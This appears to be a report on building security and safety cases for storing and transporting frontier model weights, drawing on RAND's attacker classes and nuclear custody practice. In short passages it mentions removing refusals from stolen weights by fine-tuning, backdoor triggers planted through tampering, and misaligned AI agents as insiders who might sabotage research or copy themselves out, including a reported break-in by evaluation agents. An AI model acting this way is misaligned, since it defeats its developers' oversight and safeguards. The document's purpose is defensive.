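# Security and safety cases for storing and transporting frontier model weights

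## What model weights are and why their storage needs a case

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and nearly everything it can do comes from a long list of numbers called its weights. The weights start out random. During training, software compares the model's prediction of the next word in a passage with the actual word, then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of words, the developer stops training and the weights stay fixed. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) describes weights as massive matrices (tables of numbers) that are stored in data centres and sometimes still on researchers' laptops. The architecture, which takes much less information to describe, specifies how the model multiplies and adds these tables. Anyone with the weights, the architecture and enough suitable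 chips can run the model.

Model weights are files, so people can copy, steal, corrupt or lose them like any other file. But a single weight file is unusually valuable, and a thief needs unusually little else to use it.

### How large the file is

The number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) and the precision (how many bits the computer uses to store each one) determine the size of a model's weights.

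file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB), which fits on a single drive small enough for a coat pocket. Rounding every number to 8 bits, called quantisation, reduces this to 1 TB, usually with little harm to the model's answers. Kimi K3, a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, and would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits.

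Quantisation matters for custody because a thief can shrink the weights before taking them, so a guard watching for 2 TB to leave the building could miss the theft.

### Three states and many copies

Weights are at rest when stored on a disk, a tape or a drive in a safe, in transit when moving over a network or in a vehicle, and in use when held in the memory of the chips that run the model. Encryption protects them well in the first two states, since nobody needs to read the numbers during storage or transport. Protecting weights in use is harder because the chips normally compute on unencrypted numbers. Confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a program's memory even from the machine's operator, partly addresses this problem, and RAND (2024), in the announcement of its study of weight security, lists it among the measures that laboratories should adopt first. Storage and transport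 cover only the first two states, but every stored copy exists so that someone can eventually load it, which requires bringing the copy and its decryption keys together.

Developers also rarely keep just one copy of the weights. Training runs crash, so developers save checkpoints, snapshots from which a run can restart, and back them up. A full checkpoint is larger than the finished model. One common training recipe stores a 32-bit version of each parameter and two 32-bit running averages, or 12 bytes per parameter. That comes to 12 TB for the example model, though a thief needs only the part that holds the weights. Serving the model requires more copies. If one chip has 200 GB of memory (a round figure for illustration), the 16-bit model needs at least ten chips, and every such group holds a complete copy. A developer with 20 checkpoints, a backup of each and 50 serving groups (all invented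 counts) has 90 places from which a thief could steal most of the model's value.

This discussion concerns closed weights, which a developer keeps to itself and lets customers use only through an interface. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) observes that guarding a particular copy then serves no purpose. Whether to publish is a separate question with its own literature.

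### What theft, alteration and loss would cost

Someone who steals model weights gets the result of a very large investment. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Reproducing such a model would take chips, data and training methods, whereas a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run the model. RAND estimated the cost of running a model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, GPT-4's training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These are 2024 prices and will have changed, but no plausible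 change would close the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it.

The commercial loss is probably the smaller part of the damage. Filters on requests and answers, staff who watch for abuse, and the power to close accounts protect against misuse only while the model runs on the developer's own servers. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who holds the weights can undo this with a short additional round of training on examples in which the model complies, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original run. Thiergart ranks the loss of safeguards, and of any say over who uses the model, well above the loss of intellectual property. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls safeguards relatively easy to remove once weights are public.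 A thief may not even need the additional training, because a checkpoint from before the safety training never had the refusals. This is a good reason to guard old checkpoints as closely as the finished model.

A developer cannot revoke leaked weights the way a bank cancels a card or a software company revokes a licence key, because a thief can run the model without any contact with the developer. If the thief promises to delete the file, nobody can check. The developer can therefore do very little to recover from a leak, and nearly all the protection has to come before one happens.

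Undetected changes to the weights are a different harm. Nobody can find wrong values by reading through a trillion numbers. An intruder who can write to the file might degrade the model slightly, or train in a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain phrase comes up, and ordinary tests could miss either. Thiergart warns of covert sabotage with gradual effects that wastes a developer's time and computing power before anyone suspects it. The standard defence is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. It works only if someone took the fingerprint while the file was sound and kept it where the intruder could not replace it. After the model-sharing site Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. How reliable such a finding is depends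 on what the investigators could compare the files against.

Permanent loss is unlikely for a model with many serving copies, but it is a real risk for a retired model or an encrypted archive whose keys have gone missing. The developer could pay to train the model again, but large training runs seldom repeat exactly. The new model would differ somewhat from the original, so the original's safety test results would not automatically apply to it. Investigators who needed the original to explain an accident would also be unable to examine it.

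Keeping more copies of the weights protects against loss but also raises the risk of theft. Suppose, with invented figures, that each copy has a 1 percent chance per year of being destroyed and a 1 percent chance of being stolen, and that these events are independent. Going from one copy to three cuts the chance of losing them all from 1 percent to 0.01³, or one in a million, but raises the chance that at least one is stolen from 1 percent to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. Real copies share buildings, staff and passwords, so the chance of losing them all is higher than one in a million, but the tradeoff remains. An engineer worried about fire may find a backup policy prudent that someone worried about spies finds reckless, so somebody has to weigh both risks together.

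### Nuclear material, pathogens and weights

Other fields have guarded dangerous things for decades, but their methods may not all work for model weights. Nuclear custody, for example, relies heavily on the physical properties of the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb, so a thief must remove a measurable amount. Detectors at a gate can pick up the plutonium's radiation, and after a theft the storeroom holds less than the amount recorded in the ledger.

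Weights have none of these properties. They have no minimum mass, they emit nothing, and a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so an inventory can detect a missing disk but not a copied file. Pathogens are a closer comparison, because a thief can grow more from a trace of a culture, and the vial may look untouched. But the thief must keep the pathogen alive and know how to grow it, whereas a copy of the weights is exact and does not degrade in transit.

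Stealing a model's weights does require copying a minimum amount of data. For the example model this is roughly a terabyte, far more than a password or a page of design notes, and RAND gives this size as a reason that theft of weights is easier to monitor or prevent than theft of other secrets. The minimum is the closest equivalent to the kilograms in the plutonium comparison, though quantisation reduces it.

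### The public record of theft

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model leaked irreversibly: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The two statements are compatible if theft means a break-in, because both leaks came from people with authorized access. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and Mistral had given its model to early customers. For the owner, this distinction matters little because the files are just as public either way.

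No confirmed theft of a frontier laboratory's weights appears to have come to light between then and mid-November 2026. (A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its day.) The nearest event is the breach of Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. On 6 October, it found that an outsider was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Fireworks at first had no evidence of access to customers' models. In its 9 November update, Fireworks said that the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) words this as "incomplete models", and Inc. Russia also lists weights among the compromised data. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during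 October breaches* (Greig, 2026) mentions only datasets and other AI-related data.

In this incident, outsiders reached stored weights through stolen credentials, and the company took about a month to find out. It would be wrong to call it the first theft of a frontier model, because the models belonged to customers of a hosting firm and "incomplete" could mean anything from a useless fragment to a nearly whole file.

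Other recent cases involve different kinds of secrets. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than 2,000 pages on the chips and software behind the company's AI supercomputers, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In October prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The allegation concerns confidential conversations about the company's technology, and the case has not yet gone to trial. In both cases, according to prosecutors, an insider risked prison to obtain an AI company's secrets.

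The short record of known incidents is weak evidence that weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may not notice, and a victim who does may prefer to keep quiet. There are too few known incidents to estimate a failure rate the way an insurer does for house fires, so confidence has to come from an argument about the particular system.

### Safety cases, security cases and the RAND scale

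A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power already write them. This definition follows UK Defence Standard 00-56. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites that standard and two 2024 papers that applied the idea to advanced AI. A safety case starts from a claim, such as that the archive copy of the example model will remain readable for ten years. The author splits it into smaller claims (the drives will last, someone will replace those that fail, the keys will survive) and supports each with evidence such as failure records, test restorations and maintenance logs. A reader who disagrees can then point to the step that fails.

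A security case has the same form as a safety case but deals with an adversary who adapts, which changes what counts as evidence. If a drive has failed once in a thousand trials, an engineer can reasonably expect about the same failure rate next year. The engineer can't assume the same of a lock that has stopped a thousand burglars, because the next one may have studied it and found another way in. Weights in storage and transport need both kinds of argument. The two belong in a single document, called "the case" in this report, because keeping extra copies makes loss less likely but theft more likely.

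The scale RAND published in May 2024 is still the common standard for gauging attackers. It has five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker than the last.

- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop most professional attackers who act opportunistically and put in moderate effort.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and hostile insiders.
- SL4 should stop most routine operations by the leading state cyber agencies.
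- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The wording is more cautious at the highest level because, according to RAND, some of the measures against the most capable states are not yet feasible. A year after publication, Thiergart was co-leading a cross-industry task force of about 40 people that took its name and goal from the fifth level.

The scale has two limits that matter for a case. First, RAND offers the levels as guidelines and warns against treating them as requirements or a compliance regime, so a laboratory that has implemented the SL3 measures still has to show that they work together in its own buildings and on its own copies. Second, the study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. RAND acknowledges that integrity and availability matter but leaves them aside, so a laboratory could reach SL5 without knowing whether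 its archive copy is intact or whether anyone will be able to open it in ten years.

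## Stating the claim and the adversary it is made against

A case starts with one statement, the top claim, which everything else in the document has to support. If the claim is vague, a reviewer cannot tell which evidence is missing, and the developer can defend it whatever happens.

### A claim that could turn out false

Suppose the developer of the example model writes, "We store our model weights securely." Nobody can test this claim, because a reader can't tell whether it covers all 90 copies counted earlier or only the archive, which thieves the developer has in mind, or how long the claim applies. If a foreign intelligence service stole a checkpoint, the developer could still maintain that its storage had been secure by industry standards.

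A testable version is longer and more awkward. Every figure in this one is invented:

> From January 2027 to December 2028, three encrypted archive copies of the model will sit at sites A and B or travel between them. If leading state agencies mount up to five standard operations against these copies, each with help from one authorised employee, the chance that they obtain more than 50 GB of readable weights is at most 1 percent. The chance that the developer ends the period without an intact copy it can load is at most 0.1 percent.

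This claim covers three of the 90 copies. It excludes the 50 serving groups, and a thief who finds the archive too hard to steal from will try one of those. A narrow claim can be true even when the weights are poorly protected overall, so the author also has to list the copies it leaves out and name the document that covers them.

The 50 GB threshold also needs a justification. At 4 bits per parameter, the example model takes up 500 GB, so 50 GB is a tenth of a heavily quantised copy. Having a threshold matters more than its exact value. In the Fireworks AI breach, a threshold fixed in advance would have given outsiders a way to judge whether "incomplete model weights" amounted to a theft.

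The 1 percent applies to all five operations together. If the developer had promised 1 percent per operation, the chance of at least one success would be almost 5 percent over five independent attempts and 18 percent over twenty. To keep the total at 1 percent, each of the five operations may have only about a 0.2 percent chance of success. Nobody can measure a probability that small against real spies, so the developer has to defend it as a judgement.

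### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators define the attacker in a written description called the design basis threat. In INFCIRC/225, its recommendations on physical protection, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asks states to describe the insiders and outsiders who might try to steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. Operators design their protection against the attackers described, and inspectors use the same description to judge the result.

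The United States has had a design basis threat in regulation since 1979, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires operators to defend against it "with high assurance". The current text, eCFR's *Purpose and scope* (section 73.1), applies to fixed sites and to material in transit. It describes one threat for sabotage and one for theft of large amounts of weapons-usable material, and the attackers are nearly identical in both. They have military training, are willing to kill or be killed, and may attack in one group or several, through one entrance or many. They carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers, and they have land and water vehicles. An insider may help by opening doors and disabling alarms, or only by passing on information. Operators must also prepare for vehicle bombs, an internal threat and "a cyber attack".

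Each operator uses this general description to work out a defensive strategy for its own site (notice of the revised rule, Federal Register, 2007). The NRC reviews the threat environment every year.

Much of this approach would work for model weights. Once the adversary is written down, people don't have to debate it again for each security measure, and the same adversary applies to both transport and storage. The public text also leaves out the number of attackers and the size of any bomb, so a regulator can publish the outline of a threat without telling attackers exactly how strong they would have to be.

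The nuclear industry's division of responsibility would not work for model weights. Under US rules, a nuclear plant operator does not have to defend against an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, because national defence is the government's job. The same rule for weights would excuse the developer from defending against the most capable thieves. The nuclear description of the adversary also concentrates on people who arrive in person with weapons, whereas someone stealing a file may never come near the building, so an AI developer would have to expand its mention of "a cyber attack" into most of the document.

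No regulator appears to have written a design basis threat for model weights. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commit to naming the threat actors they protect against, but each company writes its own description of them.

### RAND's attackers and their methods

In practice, developers and researchers borrow the five operational capacity classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5, from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND defines each class by the resources available to a single operation, and bases its five Security Levels on these classes.

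| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing prepared |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Own tools, no access to the target |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as intercepted communications |
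| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

The example claim is made against OC4 operations. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable states can each run more than 100 such operations a year, so the developer would have to justify assuming a limit of five against one archive.

RAND also lists 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories:

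- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the access control system
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual routes to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- supply chains
- human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion

RAND interviewed 32 experts and asked them how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means one operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success. Each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means a chance of more than 80 percent.

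The list of copies in the top claim matters because a developer could spend years isolating its archive and still lose the model through a forgotten backup. For an OC4 attacker, RAND gives a score of 5 to finding an additional, less secure copy of the data and 2 to gaining digital access to an air-gapped network (one with no connection to the outside). For an OC5 attacker, the score for air-gapped access rises to 4.

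For these scores, RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 defences, plus whichever defence the vector has to overcome. It counted an attack as successful if it took the thief one useful step towards the weights, so the scores are not probabilities of theft. The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and much less about states. RAND thinks the scores may be too low, because most of the advanced operations its interviewees knew of never became public.

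The scores are more useful for deciding which attacks a case has to address. Nine of the 38 vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for at least one class of state attacker, although RAND's own text counts eight. They include armed break-ins, planted job candidates and signals that leak from equipment. A developer whose claim stops at OC3 can set these aside with a sentence of explanation, while one that names OC4 needs an answer to eight of them. (The ninth, military takeover, rises above 1 only at OC5.)

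RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state that wants to steal weights in secret. A developer whose own government might send agents or police to its premises has a harder problem, and the description of the adversary should cover whether that government is included.

### The strongest adversary, and the model itself

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 task force, adopts RAND's top class of attacker almost word for word: about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is written mainly for a developer close to automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more for its research inside the company than for what customers pay to use it. Unlike RAND's study, the draft covers integrity and availability as well as secrecy.

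The task force wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. A developer that named OC5 in a claim today would be promising something nobody has yet shown how to deliver, so the example claim stops at OC4.

The draft also treats misaligned or compromised AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out, as a distinct kind of insider. OpenAI reported that AI agents it was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet offer defences specific to misaligned models, but they expect the measures against states to provide much of the protection needed.

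An archived model can't act, because no computer is running it. The risk comes from running copies of it, or other running models, that write the storage software, hold an engineer's credentials or handle requests for access. The "authorised employee" in the example claim therefore has to include any AI agent with the same permissions. Approvals from two instances of one model should count as one, because the instances are likely to make the same mistake about a suspicious request, whereas two people may well disagree.

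### What developers currently promise

Google DeepMind ties its commitments most directly to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it.

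The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses its own capability thresholds. A High capability model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards, including security controls, before releasing one. A Critical capability model could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards during its development as well. The framework does not commit OpenAI to a RAND security level.

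Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard's security measures were meant to protect against criminal groups and most insiders, roughly OC3, but not sophisticated state operations. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the new version drops the pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, so inadequate security no longer necessarily stops development.

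These commitments link a capability to a level of protection, and Anthropic's 2025 standard also names the adversary. None of them specifies which copies it covers, for how long, or how much risk remains. A developer could meet any of them and still have no top claim for its archive.

### How long the weights have to stay secret

The two-year period in the example claim may be too long or too short, depending on how soon other people could get the same abilities without access to the archive.

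Rivals may simply catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best models with public weights trailed the best closed models by about a year. In October 2025, using a different measure, it estimated an average lag of about three months. If the shorter figure holds and the example model leads the field in January 2027, anyone could download a rough equivalent that spring.

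Better methods also let rivals catch up with less computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, cites evidence that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that starts two years after the original run needs an eighth of the computing power that run used.

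A rival can shorten the wait further through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers an existing one gives its users. RAND scores distillation at 2 for OC3 and OC4 and at 3 for OC5, and warns that this could change very rapidly. Storing the weights more securely does not prevent distillation, because it relies on the model's answers.

Rivals may also learn how the developer built the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. This knowledge is in code, documents and people's heads, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in conversation at a party. The report lists 44 ways of obtaining them, most of which also apply to weights. The participating experts worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal something by accident. A stolen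 idea stays valuable for anywhere from weeks to years.

All this weakens the commercial argument for securing an old model much more than it weakens the safety argument. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method is useful only to those with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A thief can run stolen weights straight away, so they are more useful than a training method to a criminal or terrorist group that could never train a frontier model.

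In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's weights study, says that the attacker's goal determines whether stolen weights lose their value once newer models surpass them. A government that wants to lead the field will lose interest in last year's model, but a person who wants help with a weapon will not, because the model is as capable as it was on the day of the theft. Public models may eventually give that person equal help, but their average lag behind frontier models across many tests is poor evidence about one dangerous ability.

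In the situation Thiergart and colleagues describe, where a model does AI research itself, even three months of exclusive use might decide who builds the next one. Weight security also protects some of the know-how, because weights can reveal innovations that went into them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. They treat protecting the weights as a precondition for protecting insights.

The weights should stay secret for as long as they are dangerous, and the model's market value is a poor guide to how long that is. For the example model, the developer might keep the two-year date as a point of review and add the condition that the weights stay secret until models with public weights match it on the abilities that made it dangerous. That could take months for some abilities and may never happen for others, because responsible developers would decline to publish models that have them.

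### From the claim to the evidence

Engineers often set out a case as claims, arguments and evidence. The argument is the reason that the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim above it. It is easy for authors to leave out the argument because the connection looks obvious to them.

Take one branch of the example case, the theft of an archive drive on the road between sites A and B.

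1. The author states the claim: a person who steals the drive cannot read the weights on it.
2. The author gives the argument: encrypted data is useless without the key. The claim therefore holds if all the weights on the drive are encrypted, if the thief cannot get the key, and if nobody can break the cipher during the period of secrecy.
3. The author attaches evidence to each of these smaller claims. A technician who had no part in preparing the drive examines its raw contents. The key system's log shows who held which key shares on the day of the journey. For the cipher, the evidence is the published record of attempts to break it.
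4. A colleague then looks for ways in which the claim could be false although all the evidence is genuine. The computer that encrypted the files may still hold a readable copy, or a guard on the truck may have a friend among the holders of the key shares.

Engineers call the doubts in the last step "defeaters." The author has to answer each one with another claim and evidence for it, or narrow the claim it challenges. If the author can't answer the doubt about the readable copy on the loading computer, the developer can still claim that the drive is safe on the road, but not that the whole move is safe.

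Spelling out the argument also shows when evidence is weaker than it looks. For example, a certificate for the drive's encryption feature is evidence that the drive can encrypt, but not that anyone switched the feature on.

### One case for storage and transport

Nuclear engineers already have a method for making a single safety case that covers both storage and transport. A dual-purpose cask is a container that holds spent reactor fuel in storage, often for decades, and then carries it to another site. Storage and transport have different rules and acceptance criteria. At an IAEA conference in 2010, many countries expressed interest in making the two safety cases consistent, and according to Kumano, the agency set up a working group to develop an integrated one. IAEA's *Methodology for a Safety Case of a Dual Purpose Cask* (2020) gives advice on the structure and contents of an integrated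 case.

The storage and transport halves of the safety case have to be connected because the cask ages in storage before it travels. Most of its parts are used in both storage and transport, and inspectors cannot see the inner ones, such as the basket that holds the fuel, without opening the cask. The argument that the cask is fit to travel therefore relies on an account of how storage affected it. By then, the standards may also have changed, and the people who wrote the original case may have retired.

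Weights in an archive have the same problem on a shorter timescale. The first level of the case, adapted for the example model, is a single claim: throughout the stated period, every archive copy is protected against theft, alteration and loss, in storage and in transit, and is fit to move when the developer needs to. The second level adapts the main topics of the cask case.

| Topic | For a cask | For the example weights |
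|---|---|---|
| Containment | Radioactive material stays inside | Nobody outside the approved group obtains more than 50 GB of readable weights |
| Criticality safety | The fuel cannot start a chain reaction | A copy and enough key shares to open it come together only in an approved weight enclave |
| Structure and heat | The cask withstands impacts and high temperatures | The drives stay readable after the shocks, heat and damp they may meet |
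| Ageing | Parts and fuel still meet the limits after years of storage | Media, keys and ciphers stay sound until the next inspection |
| Operation and management | Staff load, check and move casks by a set procedure | The developer can account for every copy and every handover |
| Decommissioning | The owner disposes of the cask safely | The developer can show that it destroyed a retired copy or its keys |

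The criticality row is a useful analogy. Like two masses of fissile material, an encrypted copy and its keys can each be harmless alone but dangerous together. Radiation shielding has no counterpart, since a drive on a shelf does not harm the people near it. Unlike the cask case, the case for weights must also claim that staff will detect any alteration of a copy before they load it.

Each claim in the last column needs evidence from both storage and transport, and the two sets have to fit together. If the transport evidence relies on a drive having left site A with a correct hash, the storage evidence has to show that somebody checked the hash that morning. When separate teams write separate documents, each can assume that the check is the other's job.

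The cask method can structure the case, but the evidence that the weights are secure against an adversary has to come from elsewhere. Unlike corrosion or an impact, a thief can choose to act when protection is weakest. Staff can also make another copy of the weights in an afternoon, which they can't do with fuel.

No developer appears to have published a complete case for its stored and transported weights. Anthropic's report on activating AI Safety Level 3 in May 2025 comes fairly close, because it describes actual security controls, including a limit on outbound data. The SL5 draft lists controls that a very secure developer would need. Neither document gives a full argument that the protections are sufficient for a given set of copies.

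### Confirmation bias and adapting adversaries

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the case missed serious dangers. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway and treated the case as paperwork. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the format itself encourages this, because people whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for and find evidence that it is.

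A developer that has never detected a theft of its weights can easily come to believe that its archive is secure and that the security case only has to record that fact.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would start from what could go wrong. A developer can go further by paying a separate team to write an opposing case, which argues that an OC4 attacker can get the weights, and having reviewers read the two together. The precise top claim helps because the opposing team knows exactly what it has to show. It is uncertain whether this cures the bias, because there is little experimental evidence on how well safety cases work in any form, and a team paid by the developer may not want its case to succeed.

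The adapting adversary is the harder problem. Suppose a hired team makes 30 independent attempts to steal an archive copy and all of them fail. If real attackers were a random sample from the same population as the hired team, the developer could be 95 percent confident that an attempt succeeds less than about 10 percent of the time. Supporting the example claim's figure of 0.2 percent would take about 1,500 failed attempts. Even that many failures would not establish the claim against a state agency, because state agencies are not drawn from the same population as hired security consultants.

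This objection is correct about frequencies, and a case that rested on them would fail. But parts of a case can rest on limits that hold however skilled the attacker is. If the only link out of a room can carry 1 GB a day, an attacker who has taken over every computer inside still needs 50 days to send out 50 GB. The developer must then show that no other link exists and that the limit works. This is difficult, but it depends on facts about the developer's own building rather than on the skill of an unknown attacker.

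Where no such limit exists, the percentages are expert judgements about the adversary described in the case, and the case should label them that way, as RAND does with its scores. They also go out of date. The NRC reviews threats every year, which is a sensible minimum for AI because attackers' tools change faster there than in the nuclear industry. The case should also list events that would immediately suspend it, such as a published attack on the drives' encryption or the discovery of an unrecorded copy.

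## Accounting for every copy and controlling who can use it

The example claim covers three archive copies at two sites. If an engineer made a fourth copy during a migration and forgot about it, the model could leak even if all the case's claims about locks, keys and guards were true. So the developer needs a register of copies before it can argue that they are protected.

### What the register records

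Each copy gets one entry. The values here are invented.

| Field | Example entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Fingerprints of the encrypted file and of the weights inside it | Staff can check the encrypted file without opening it, and check the weights when they load them |
| Location | Site A, vault 2, drive 0417 | An auditor can go and look |
| Custodian | A named person and a deputy | Somebody answers for the copy |
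| Key | Master key 12 | Staff can see which copies one lost or stolen key would affect |
| Purpose | Disaster recovery | Reviewers can challenge copies that nobody needs |
| Expiry | 31 December 2028 | The custodian must renew the entry or destroy the copy |

An 8-bit version of the model has a different hash from the original but is nearly as valuable to a thief, so the register has to link every quantised or retrained version to its parent. It should also include checkpoints. RAND recommends a central inventory with access control, but its wording refers to "production" models. A developer who took that literally would leave out the checkpoints and their backups, which make up 40 of the 90 copies in the example and include any saved before safety training.

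Every month, someone other than the custodian checks the register against the actual copies. For an archive drive, this person visits the vault, checks the serial number and the seal, and recomputes the hash of the encrypted file, which takes just under three hours for 2 TB at 200 MB per second. Software can check serving copies against the register. Custodians should not be able to edit the register, and few people should be able to read it, because a thief could use it to find every copy.

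### Searching for copies nobody registered

Reconciliation only checks copies that someone has registered, but ordinary work creates unregistered ones. For example, a researcher may copy the weights to a laptop for debugging, a cloud service may automatically snapshot a disk, or a crashing program may write its memory to a file.

Search software can compare stored files with the known hashes. Changing a single byte of a file would prevent a match, so the software should also hash files in blocks and look for any block that matches. No block of a quantised copy will match, but the number and dimensions of its tables may still identify it. An encrypted copy has no visible structure, so it can be detected only by its size. If a storage cluster has 3,000 TB in use and known files account for 2,996 TB, the other 4 TB could hold two copies of the example model at 16 bits, or eight at 4 bits.

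Two teams that search separately can estimate how many copies both have missed. Say one team finds eight unregistered copies and the other finds six, with four on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's copies, so its six are probably about half of all the copies, which suggests a total of 12. The teams have found ten between them, so about two remain. This method, which ecologists use to count fish, assumes that all the copies are about equally easy to find, so it works for forgotten copies but not for one that a thief has hidden.

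### Why a balanced register cannot reveal a theft

Nuclear plants reconcile their stocks with a simple equation. At the end of each period, staff measure all the material in a defined area and calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A store that opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg should hold 90 kg. If staff measure 89.8 kg, 0.2 kg is unaccounted for. This may not be theft, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to pipes and containers. Inspectors therefore check whether the gap is too large for these causes to explain. This test is weak in a big plant. If 8,000 kg of plutonium passes through in a year and measurements are accurate to 1 percent, ordinary error could explain a gap of 80 kg, which is ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. So inspectors also use seals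 and cameras to find out whether anyone opened a container between counts.

The same equation works for copies of weights. Suppose the developer starts the quarter with 90 copies, makes 12 and destroys 18. It should end the quarter with 84, and if it counts 84, the balance is zero. Counting files involves no measurement error, so even a difference of one needs an explanation.

If an intruder copied a checkpoint to a server abroad during that quarter, the balance would still be zero, because the developer still started with 90 drives, made 12, destroyed 18 and counted 84. A balanced register is good evidence that no drives are missing, but it provides no evidence about whether anyone has copied one.

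### Counting decryptions instead

Since a stolen encrypted file is useless without its key, the developer should count decryptions as well as copies. The key system logs each decryption, and someone matches the log entries to approved requests. If the log has 212 entries but only 211 requests were approved, one decryption needs investigating.

The volume of data read from storage gives a second check. If each of the 50 serving groups loads the 2 TB model twice a month, reads should total 200 TB for the month. A total of 202 TB could mean that someone read the whole model one extra time. Failed and repeated loads make the total less reliable, which reintroduces measurement error.

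Neither check would catch a thief who waits for an approved load and then copies the readable weights from the machine's memory. The key system should therefore unlock copies only for machines inside a weight enclave, which limits outbound data. The logs must also be stored where an intruder with administrator rights cannot edit them.

### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program gets only the access needed for the job. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not need flexible read access to the full file. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends limiting access to weights by role and privilege. For the example archive, the developer could divide roles so that nobody has both a copy and its key. Storage engineers would move encrypted drives but could not request decryption, while the people who approve decryption would have no access to the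 vault.

Outside auditors are harder to accommodate. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish argue that auditors who can only send questions to a model cannot examine it properly, because much of the research into its inner workings needs the weights. But sending out copies is risky, as the Mistral leak showed. Volkov and colleagues therefore propose giving auditors access to the weights in a secure room, where they can work freely but can't carry data out.

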